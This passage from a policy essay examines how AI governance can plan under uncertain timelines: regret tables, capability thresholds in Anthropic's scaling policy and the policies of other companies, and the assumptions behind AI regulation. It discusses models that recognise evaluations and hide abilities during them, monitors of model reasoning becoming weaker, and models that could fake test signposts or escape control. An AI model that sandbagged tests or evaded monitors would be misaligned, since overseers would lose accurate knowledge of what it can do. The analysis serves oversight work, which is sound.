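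Adding more questions soon makes the grid unmanageable. Convergence Analysis puts the practical limit at about four to six. A study of European competition law had 486 possible combinations of variables, so it examined most of the variables separately. Another study, with 14 variables and more than 15 million combinations, used an expert survey and a computer to reduce these to four scenarios. The survey brought back some of the dependence on expert forecasts that scenario planning is supposed to avoid.

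### Searching for the futures in which a policy fails

In robust decision making, a RAND method, analysts test a proposed policy against hundreds or thousands of futures, much as Davis did with the armoured invasion. They then use a computer to search for what the cases where it fails have in common.

Suppose a government plans to wait until a company reports a dangerous model and then impose emergency controls. Analysts simulate 1,000 futures, varying how quickly AI improves after it automates coding, how long officials take to act, how often companies' tests miss a danger, and how far behind the competitors are. The plan fails in 200 of them.

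A search finds that 150 of these failures are among the 180 futures in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming all human researchers in under nine months and officials need more than four months to act. These two conditions cover 75 per cent of the failures, and the plan fails in 83 per cent of the futures that meet them. Officials could draft the emergency order in advance, so that they could issue it in two weeks, and run the test again.

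The search also gives forecasters a better question, which is whether there is a serious chance of going from automated coding to superhuman research in under nine months. Officials no longer need to know the year in which AGI will arrive, and if they can easily shorten their own response time, they may not need an answer to the new question either.

The method's weak point is its model of how harm would happen, because AI planners don't agree on this. A policy could pass in all 1,000 futures because they all contain the same mistake. Few, if any, full analyses of this kind seem to exist for AI policy, so the method's value there is largely untested.

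### A small regret table

Planners can compare policies across a set of futures by measuring each policy's regret, the difference between how well it does in a given future and how well the best available policy would have done there.

The costs below, in billions of dollars, are invented. They include the price of the policy and the harm it fails to prevent. Regret is in brackets.

| Policy | AI research automated in 2027 | In 2032 | After 2045 | Largest regret |
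|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build all defences now | 40 (0) | 45 (15) | 50 (45) | 45 |
| Wait for clearer evidence | 120 (80) | 50 (20) | 5 (0) | 80 |
| Start slow projects now and buy the rest later | 60 (20) | 30 (0) | 15 (10) | 20 |

If automation comes in 2027, building everything now costs 40, the least of the three policies. Waiting costs 120, so its regret is 120 − 40 = 80. The staged policy is best in only one of the futures, but its largest regret, 20, is lower than that of the other two. Planners who can't agree on probabilities might choose it for that reason.

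The choice is sensitive to the numbers. If the slow projects were not ready in time and the staged policy cost 90 in the 2027 future, its largest regret would rise to 50, and building everything now would rank first instead. Adding a bad option can also change the ranking. A fourth policy that cost 10 in the 2027 future and 200 in the others would reduce the lowest cost for 2027 from 40 to 10. This would also raise the staged policy's largest regret to 50, even though the staged policy itself had not changed.

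Probabilities still matter. If planners want the lowest average cost and consider the two later futures equally likely, building everything now becomes the better choice once they put the chance of automation in 2027 above about 56 per cent. Someone who accepts the November forecast could reasonably make that choice, but most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel could not. The table shows that they need to settle whether the chance is above that threshold.

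### When a forecast should decide the policy

Many preparations are useful whenever the danger arrives. For example, an agreement about whom to call when a dangerous model escapes costs little and would be as useful in 2047 as in 2027. Forecasts matter much more for options that are expensive and take years to build, because a government can't afford all of them and can't wait until the danger appears to start building.

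Suppose, for example, that the technology for checking a pause agreement takes three years to develop. If a government might need it at the end of 2030, Dewar's rule implies that work should start at the end of 2027. If the government might need it by the end of 2027, work should have started in 2024, and officials now have to ask whether spending more could shorten it.

Dewar's rule uses the earliest plausible date, and forecasters may disagree less about that than about the median. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates in August for the full automation of coding:

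| Forecaster | 10 per cent chance by | 50 per cent chance by | 90 per cent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters' 10 per cent dates were within five months of each other, though their medians were more than two years apart and their 90 per cent dates were 40 years apart. On any of the three forecasts, a government should have begun its slow projects immediately. The forecasters are colleagues who use the same model, so a wider group would disagree more.

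An early forecast date is not enough to justify the most disruptive policies. In November, Lifland and colleagues called for companies to pause or slow the development of the most advanced AI, because they think companies are not on track to make an automated researcher safe. A pause that begins ten years too soon could delay medical and economic benefits for a decade, and one that begins after an AI has escaped human control would be useless. Officials can make the decision easier by preparing the legal powers and inspections beforehand, but they still have to judge how likely the danger is in the next year or two.

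## Planning around capability thresholds: Anthropic's scaling policy

Forecasters disagree about when AI will become dangerous, so several companies tie their safety measures to what their models can do rather than to dates. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023 and has revised it eight times. The company has logged the changes and its reasons for them, so the policy's revision history is probably the best record of how capability thresholds work in practice.

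### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment begins with a threat model, which is an account of how an AI system could lead to serious harm. In one of Anthropic's, somebody with an undergraduate science degree uses a model to make a chemical or biological weapon. The company asks what a model would have to be able to do for this to work, and sets the capability threshold there. It then promises to do the following:

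1. Test new models for signs of the ability.
2. Treat the commitment as triggered if a model reaches the threshold.
3. Put the specified safeguards in place, such as filters that block questions about making weapons, and stronger protection against theft of the model.
4. If the safeguards aren't ready, hold the model back or stop training it until they are.

Someone who expects AGI in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2047 can both accept this rule, because it requires little until a model needs the safeguards.

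But the company needs enough warning to build them. Under its first policy, Anthropic was supposed to set its tests so that a model would fail them well before it became dangerous. The margin was a sixfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power and improvements in method. How long that margin lasts depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes an illustration in which effective compute normally grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a sixfold increase takes about ten months (log 6 ÷ log 9 = 0.82 years). If progress is twice as fast, it takes about five months. So a policy without dates still depends on a forecast of how fast models will improve.

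Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024. It had concluded that the science of testing models was too immature for it to predict how large the margin should be.

### Three years of revisions

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models of 2023, and the stricter ASL-3 would apply to models that could help people make weapons. The company defined both in detail but left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, because it couldn't yet tell what safeguards more powerful models would require.

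| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Dropped the sixfold margin, added a threshold for AI research, and stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger |
| March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below |
| 14 May 2025 | Narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop |
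| 22 May 2025 | Activated ASL-3 for a new model, Claude Opus 4 |
| February 2026 | Rewrote the policy and removed the commitment to pause |
| April and July 2026 | Reworded the AI research threshold |

Some of the changes fixed real problems. Anthropic had promised to run its full set of tests every three months, and found that its teams were spending their time repeating tests instead of improving them. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) also admits to several lapses in the first year. One round of tests was three days late, a minor lapse. More seriously, some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. A company that underestimates its model may not notice that the model has reached a threshold, though Anthropic considered the risk low.

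The change of 14 May 2025 is harder to judge. Until then, the ASL-3 security standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill to steal a model. Anthropic explained that its weapons threat model involved many people getting unrestricted answers, which they were more likely to do by tricking the model than by stealing it. This is plausible, but the company made the standard easier to meet eight days before it had to meet it, and an outsider can't tell whether better analysis or the deadline prompted the change.

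### What the thresholds achieved

When it announced the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) credited the policy with pushing the company to build stronger safeguards, especially "classifiers", which are separate AI systems that check questions and answers for dangerous content. It also said that ASL-3 had proved feasible at a reasonable cost.

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea and later led the rewrite at Anthropic, has explained that the threshold helped coordinate people with different managers and priorities. To make a model hard to trick, engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products, product teams had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers blocked, and other companies that sold access to Claude had to apply the same rules. Because Anthropic had publicly committed itself to ASL-3, one official had the authority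 to coordinate them. The Pentagon's joint planners mostly lacked that authority over the military services.

Anthropic and Karnofsky are both judging their own work, and nobody knows what safeguards the company would have built without the policy. But the classifiers were in place when the company decided it needed them.

Anthropic also says it set an example. OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. They might well have published them anyway, since METR was promoting the idea and the British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

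### The biology threshold

Anthropic hoped its thresholds would also produce agreement about risk. When a model became able to help make biological weapons, the company would show its evidence to governments and competitors, and they would act too. This mostly didn't happen, and the company found the thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

The policy's main example is biology. Claude models now pass most of the biology tests that Anthropic can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing a test is very different from making a weapon, so the results don't show that the risk is high, either. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, before it had settled the question.

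To get better evidence, the company supported a large "wet-lab" trial, in which people work with real laboratory materials. The results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Suppose a trial takes eight months and the company releases a better model every four. If the trial finds that the old model helped beginners a great deal, the newer ones are probably at least as dangerous, but a finding that it helped them little is very little evidence that a model two generations later is safe.

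Ambiguity about whether a safeguard is necessary matters less when the safeguard is cheap. Anthropic could afford to apply ASL-3 without resolving that ambiguity. The ambiguity is a much bigger problem when the safeguard is a pause that could cost billions of dollars, or when the company needs to persuade a government that doesn't want to regulate.

### Should a company be able to relax its promises?

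Under its old policy, Anthropic had committed to pausing if it lacked the required safeguards, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI. The February 2026 version removed that commitment. Semafor reported that one executive saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

Karnofsky thinks the pause commitment was a mistake from the start because the higher levels seemed to require protection against the best-equipped state hackers, which a RAND study had called "currently not possible". Anthropic would have had to pause, perhaps for years, while less careful companies went ahead. He thinks the pause might have been worthwhile if it had alarmed governments into acting, but the evidence was so ambiguous that they would probably have ignored it.

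Karnofsky also argues that the commitment distorted the company's judgment. If Anthropic decided a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to stop its main business. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that no model had, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions. In his view, a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable, because staff then try to meet it instead of looking for a way around it.

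Critics reply that a commitment is meant to make a company act when it would rather not, so a promise it can drop once it becomes burdensome is worth little. Some say that Anthropic's employees had told them to treat the policy as an explicit commitment and to hold the company to it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for this impression, but points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments.

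The critics have a strong case about the timing. When Karnofsky defended the change, Anthropic's leaders already thought the company had a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. One of those thresholds, for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, required safeguards beyond ASL-3. Less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic declared that a similar threshold had been met. Under the old policy, it would probably have had to produce those safeguards, pause, or change the policy under public scrutiny.

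Karnofsky's argument about achievable goals has some support as well. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a "roadmap" of goals that it can miss without having to pause. In February 2026 it set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal system that would find as many ways to trick its weapons classifiers as hundreds of outside testers could. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished in October, almost three months early. But Anthropic set the goal and judged the result, and the goal was far easier than stopping the best state hackers.

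### The policy now in force

Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. It separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what the company thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Show that users and thieves will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
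| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new types | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise governments on detection | Show the same for well-funded teams |
| Having enough access and autonomy to commit serious sabotage | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Show that the models will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automating or dramatically accelerating AI research | Record and monitor all critical AI development, research much stronger security, and test models for dangerous goals | Protect against top states and malicious insiders, including the chief executive |

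The last row shows how much the two columns can differ. Anthropic believes that a company at this threshold should be secure against its own chief executive, but says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which it defines by the AI research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and no competitor is close. In the second, every competitor that has or will soon have one can show that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic must match them. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor. In *AI 2027*, for example, OpenBrain's Chinese rival is two months behind, so a company with this policy would be free to keep using Agent-4.

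If Anthropic went ahead, it would still have to explain why in its risk report, which it must publish every three to six months. If the explanation relies largely on the risks that other companies already impose, Anthropic's board and an independent trust must both approve the report. The company says it would also strongly consider pausing in situations that these promises don't cover.

### A threshold met by expectation

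Anthropic considers the AI research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. For this second condition, automation must plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

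Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's illustration, computing power and methods each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Two years' progress is therefore 9 × 9, or 81-fold. If computing power still grows only threefold in the year, methods have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years' progress (3 × 3 × 3). AI would have to triple the pace of improvement in methods to double the overall pace.

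In July, Anthropic added that acceleration must show up in the overall pace of progress. If AI makes research twice as fast, but a shortage of chips and new ideas would otherwise have halved the pace, the two effects cancel out and the threshold isn't met, even though the company depends heavily on AI. Anthropic added this condition because it thinks the threshold should mark the start of a process that feeds on itself. It concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

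In February, before the wording settled, Anthropic said it was increasingly difficult to rule out a lower threshold and it had to rely on more subjective judgments than it would like. METR (2026) reviewed the February risk report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much.

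Anthropic's next risk report covered its models as of 15 July. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version as less certain. In it, Anthropic wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that the company's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

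METR published its own estimate, which led the AI Futures Project to move its forecast, on 5 November, after its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on an index combining many tests, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4.

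These numbers don't show whether Anthropic had reached a factor of two, because two lies well inside the interval. Outsiders also can't examine the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster.

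In a filing on 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this filing with two earlier ones and with a technical document about the company's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2.

| Date | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | This had already occurred in the past, and it might "imminently" meet the threshold |
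| 9 November | It did not think that Mythos 5.2 met the threshold, but was uncertain |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models |

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read the same evidence differently, concluding from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

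### When a trigger needs a forecast

Anthropic had a good reason to let expectations count, because test results reflect research a company has already done. Suppose AI doubles the pace of progress and the company needs six months of results to be confident of the change. By then it has made as much progress as it used to make in a year, and it still has to build the safeguards. In Dewar's terms, a signpost that appears only after the assumption has failed leaves no time to hedge. The problem may also be getting worse, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

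A trigger based on expectations gives earlier warning, but it is much harder to check. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Its forecasts for those models were among the material that METR could not publish. A company that wanted to avoid the threshold could forecast slower progress, and outsiders could not show it was wrong.

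Planning around capability thresholds therefore still requires forecasts, but of the pace of progress over the next few models rather than of when AGI will arrive. Anthropic could make these forecasts easier to check by giving outside evaluators dated predictions before each model is ready and letting them publish a score afterwards. It could also track indicators that change earlier than test results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes some, including how much of the company's research AI performs and how well staff can oversee its actions. None of these indicators measures the pace of progress directly, so someone would still have to decide what level should trigger which safeguard.

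The November declaration also exposed a gap in the policy. The promises to delay, and the strictest requirement for outside review, depend on having a "highly capable" model. Anthropic declared the threshold met because of its expected pace, though it had said the day before that its newest model did not meet it, so it isn't clear whether those promises now apply. The company said it was still evaluating what the declaration implied.

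Karnofsky could cite the declaration as evidence for his view. Anthropic made an unwelcome admission while preparing to go public, and doing so may have been easier because such an admission no longer required a pause. His critics could answer that honesty was easy because the admission had so few consequences. Both may be right. Karnofsky's view would gain support if Anthropic now introduced burdensome safeguards that its policy does not strictly require.

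One early sign came on 30 November, when Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause may cost Anthropic a lot of revenue. However, the danger from automated AI research comes mainly from models that a company uses internally, and the company can keep using those during a pause on releases. Anthropic can also end the pause whenever it likes. In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called pausing AI development itself "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wants the industry to slow down.

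### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each area has two thresholds. At "High", a model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases the model. At "Critical", a model could open up entirely new routes, and OpenAI must have safeguards while it is still developing the model.

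For self-improvement, OpenAI rates a model Critical if it works as a superhuman research scientist (a leading indicator), or if it lets the company make a generation of progress in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and keep this up for several months (a lagging indicator). The lagging indicator requires a much larger speed-up than Anthropic's factor of two, and OpenAI has to observe that speed-up, so Anthropic's threshold should trigger much earlier. However, OpenAI promises to halt development at the Critical level until it has defined adequate safeguards, while Anthropic no longer makes such a general promise.

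The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one threshold for AI that substantially accelerates progress beyond historical rates and another for AI that can automate a whole research team. The first is also worded as something that has already happened. The company releases a model that reaches a threshold only after an internal body approves the argument that the model is safe.

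All three companies take their competitors' behavior into account. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly and judges that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind warns that some of its measures will have little value unless others adopt them. So although OpenAI's promise to halt looks firmer than Anthropic's, it might not hold in the situation that Anthropic cited when it dropped its own promise.

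### The laws built on company policies

Governments have begun to require companies to have such policies, but they have left most of the content to the companies.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | Published in July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply with the binding AI Act |
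| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Write it, follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office |
| Thresholds | The company chooses them | The company chooses them | The company defines tiers of risk, including at least one that its models have not reached |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

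California's law makes a company's own promises enforceable, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But a company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have removed a commitment to pause without breaking this law. Anthropic also uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet such requirements, so a change to the scaling policy need not change its legal duties. A law of this kind may also encourage companies to promise less, since each promise exposes them to penalties if they break it.

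The EU code comes closest to a full if-then commitment. Signatories must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds it. They must also estimate when they will build a model that reaches a higher tier than any of their existing ones. These estimates give regulators some of the warning that capability thresholds don't provide, and regulators can later compare them with what happened.

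Amodei now wants American legislation to go further. He proposes requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, having outside evaluators work inside companies, and setting speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A speed limit would need a legal definition of the pace of progress, and Anthropic has found such a definition hard to write even for itself.

### The same difficulties as the Pentagon?

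Just as the Pentagon took years to define "capability", Anthropic had trouble defining its AI research threshold. In February 2026 it wrote of AI compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. These are very different, because doubling researchers' productivity usually speeds up progress by less than a factor of two. Anthropic clarified the meaning in April and revised the threshold again in July.

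Both organisations also struggled to measure what they were planning around. The Pentagon's detailed simulations were too slow to explore many possibilities, and Anthropic's wet-lab trial was too slow to keep up with its models. In both cases, the people who carried out the plan had a stake in the outcome. Military services supplied most of the requirements and the officers who approved them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and both work for a company that earns money by releasing models. METR's access to the company improves on this, but METR can't publish anything Anthropic redacts.

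The comparison with Pentagon planning is imperfect. A capability threshold describes what the AI system can do, rather than what the planner's own side can do. Anthropic can also test the model, whereas the Pentagon could only imagine the next war. This advantage shrinks if models recognise tests and behave differently during them.

The Pentagon and Anthropic also failed in nearly opposite ways. The Pentagon kept its main process for years despite criticism, and was slow to buy the mine-resistant vehicles that commanders had asked for. Anthropic had its ASL-3 safeguards ready when it needed them, but changed its harder commitments before they could constrain it. A Defense Secretary can overrule the services and move their money to prevent such failures. Nobody has that authority over competing AI companies, so each can cite the others as a reason to relax its commitments.

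## Testing the assumptions under AI policy proposals

Anthropic thought its promise to pause made sense only if its competitors made similar promises, and it dropped the promise when they did not. Most plans for governing AI depend on conditions like this, which their writers can't control and often don't mention. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji et al., 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), looked for such conditions in five American proposals.

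### What five proposals depend on

The proposals date from 2023 and 2024 and come from different sides of the debate:

- OpenAI described its own tests, safety teams and safeguards.
- The AI Now Institute and two other campaign groups wanted the government to enforce existing consumer, competition and anti-discrimination laws, and companies to prove that they comply.
- A group of 24 scholars proposed safety standards, disclosures to regulators and licences for the riskiest models.
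- SB-1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, would have required developers to hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down completely.
- Four US senators proposed a federal body to license advanced models, mainly to reduce the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

For each proposal, Narayanan and colleagues asked why to govern AI, what to govern, who should do it and how. They then checked whether the answers fitted together. For example, a proposal that relies on auditors to examine models works only if there are auditors with the necessary skill and access. RAND's researchers had found the Army's unstated assumptions in much the same way.

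The study's tables list about 25 assumptions. These are some of them:

| Assumption | Proposals that contain it |
|---|---|
| Developers need standards or frameworks for managing risk | 5 |
| Developers, users and governments need to share information | 5 |
| The government has the staff to do technical work such as setting standards | 4 |
| Independent auditors exist and can examine advanced models | 4 |
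| Developers can turn general guidance into practice | 4 |
| Somebody can identify and track risks before they cause harm | 4 |
| Developers can prevent the leak or theft of their models | 3 |
| Developers can shut a model down completely | 1 |

Narayanan and colleagues see the widely shared assumptions as opportunities. A government that doesn't know which proposal it will adopt can still pay for things that most of them need, such as channels for sharing information. This is a sensible way to act under deep uncertainty, and it resembles Davis's advice to buy building blocks useful in many wars.

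The assumptions that all five proposals share are the least informative, since hardly anyone would deny that developers need to manage risk. The assumptions about who can do the work are more informative because they could easily be false. Narayanan and colleagues cite research showing that some AI auditors lack independence and that many audits have poorly defined standards. OpenAI's proposal gave an important role to its Superalignment team, which worked on making AI systems follow human intentions, but OpenAI disbanded the team about seven months later.

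Proposals that share an assumption can all fail if it is wrong. Four of the five proposals depend on there being enough competent auditors. If there aren't, a government that abandoned one of these proposals for another might still have the same problem.

### Where the proposals differ

Four proposals give most of the oversight to government, while OpenAI's leaves it with the company. OpenAI's proposal also puts most safeguards at or after release, whereas the campaign groups and the scholars want controls during development as well.

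There was little agreement about which techniques work. Only two or three proposals relied on watermarking AI-generated content, and the same was true of tracing harm back to a model and of monitoring who uses large amounts of computing power. These counts may exaggerate the disagreement, since people who left watermarking out of their proposal may have been interested in something else rather than opposed to it.

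Proposals with the same goal can also depend on different things. The scholars' proposal and SB-1047 were both meant to prevent catastrophes. The scholars' licences would require a regulator that can judge whether a model is safe. SB-1047 had no licences but required companies that rent out computing power to identify their customers and record what those customers used. If the government can't hire people who understand the models, the licences would fail before SB-1047's requirements did.

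### How assumptions depend on each other

In an appendix, Narayanan and colleagues sort assumptions into four kinds: facts about the world, the capacity of the people involved, whether a technique works, and values. An assumption of one kind often depends on an assumption of another kind. The view that government should oversee AI, for instance, is a value, but acting on it requires a government with enough money and skilled staff.

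Assumptions can also fail together from a common cause. Regulators, auditors and AI companies all recruit from the same small group of people who can test advanced models. A shortage would weaken regulators and auditors at the same time, especially since the companies can usually pay more.

Narayanan and colleagues recommend examining such combinations but leave the work to others. This would be a large job because 25 assumptions make 300 possible pairs.

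The study also leaves out timing, because the proposals rarely discussed the order in which things should happen. It is therefore often unclear whether a proposal's writers believed that competent auditors already existed or expected them to exist by the time the rules took effect. The difference matters because a government can prepare for a condition that will take five years to meet only if someone has noticed that it hasn't been met yet.

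### Which of the five steps did CSET take?

Narayanan and colleagues note that their approach resembles assumption-based planning. They carry out the first of its five steps, finding the assumptions, except that they don't separate the load-bearing ones from the rest. They do part of the second step by citing evidence that some assumptions are doubtful, but they don't ask what events could break each one or how soon.

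They omit signposts. Their advice to fund information-sharing and attract technical staff is a form of shaping, since it would help make the assumptions true. They offer no real hedges. For example, they explain how to get more auditors, but not how to govern AI if auditors aren't ready.

Chatham House, a London research institute, recommends that policymakers say openly when a policy rests on an assumption, consider what would happen if the assumption were wrong, and rehearse the worst outcomes so that they can hedge against them. For a policy that depends on steady growth in AI performance, for example, it suggests considering the losses if performance flattens. Planners should also consider what would happen if performance grew faster than expected.

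### Applying all five steps to a testing policy

A hypothetical policy, similar to several real ones, requires developers to test each new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) for dangerous abilities before releasing it. If the model has any, the developer must delay its release until specified safeguards are ready. After release, the developer must monitor what the model does.

Many of this policy's assumptions are not load-bearing. If developers take 60 days to report their results instead of 30, for example, the regulator can send reminders or fine them. Four are load-bearing, and recent evidence suggests that all four are vulnerable.

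**Tests reveal a model's true ability.** In the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes how the model was tested, OpenAI reported more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). A model that recognises a test could hide an ability during it, or behave better than it would in ordinary use. This makes the assumption vulnerable, but the finding doesn't show that it has failed, because a model can recognise a test without cheating on it.

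**People can oversee a model by reading its reasoning.** Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Developers commonly have another AI model read this reasoning and the actions, and block anything dangerous. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls such monitors a core approach to preventing harm.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper from the institute, reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. The institute had published its expectations in May in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which drew on interviews with 25 experts about how AI systems might become harder to oversee. The institute had therefore identified a vulnerable assumption, written down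 how it might fail, and gone back to check, which covers most of the first three steps of assumption-based planning.

**Dangerous abilities stay with a few developers.** Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so nobody can withdraw it after release. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight and closed models on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

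The 93-day figure overstates how much time the policy would have had. Kimi's developers published it on 4 November, 64 days after the closed model it matched, and the gap has grown by a day each day since. But companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. A government could therefore have more time than these figures suggest if developers promptly report dangerous abilities they find during testing.

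The lag also depends on which ability is measured. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, finds a longer lag in cybersecurity. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of about 4.4 months for the length of task that models can complete. A regulator should use the figure for the danger it is worried about, because a general index could overstate or understate the lag by months.

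**There is enough warning to build the safeguards.** METR measures models by their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to METR (2026), the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. They also found that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours in a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

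The table completes the five steps. Its numerical thresholds are illustrative, and a real regulator would have to justify them.

| Assumption | Evidence that it is vulnerable | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests reveal true ability | GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was under test | A model's scores differ by more than 5 points when testers disguise the test as ordinary work | Make tests harder to recognise, and train a copy of the model to show everything it can do | Release in stages, with the power to withdraw the model |
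| Visible reasoning allows oversight | Taylor and colleagues found models becoming harder to monitor | Monitors miss more than 1 in 20 violations that testers plant | Discourage training methods that teach models to hide their reasoning | Limit what the model can access, so that a missed violation does less damage |
| Dangerous ability stays with a few developers | The open-weight models that Raschka singles out came 64 to 175 days after a closed model with the same score | The lag on dangerous abilities becomes shorter than the time needed to prepare public defences | Require tests before anyone publishes a model's weights, and improve security against theft | Build defences that work whoever has the model, such as faster software repairs |
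| Warning time exceeds response time | Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.6 months, about half the earlier figure | Two successive measurements show a doubling time below the one the policy assumes | Slow the release of more capable models | Build part of the safeguards before any model reaches the trigger |

Dewar's team wanted signposts that were unambiguous and hard to fake. A model may be able to fake the signpost for testing, a problem the Army's planners did not face. If the model recognizes that the disguised version is also a test, its two scores will be the same and the signpost won't appear. A regulator would do better to also look for cases in which users get a released model to do something it had failed to do in tests. That evidence is much harder to fake, but it is available only after the release.

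The signpost for open-weight models can also come too late. Nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have downloaded it, so the regulator needs a signpost that appears while the lag still leaves time to act. If building public defences takes a year, the lag is already too short, and Dewar's rule implies that work on them should start now.

### When should the trigger come?

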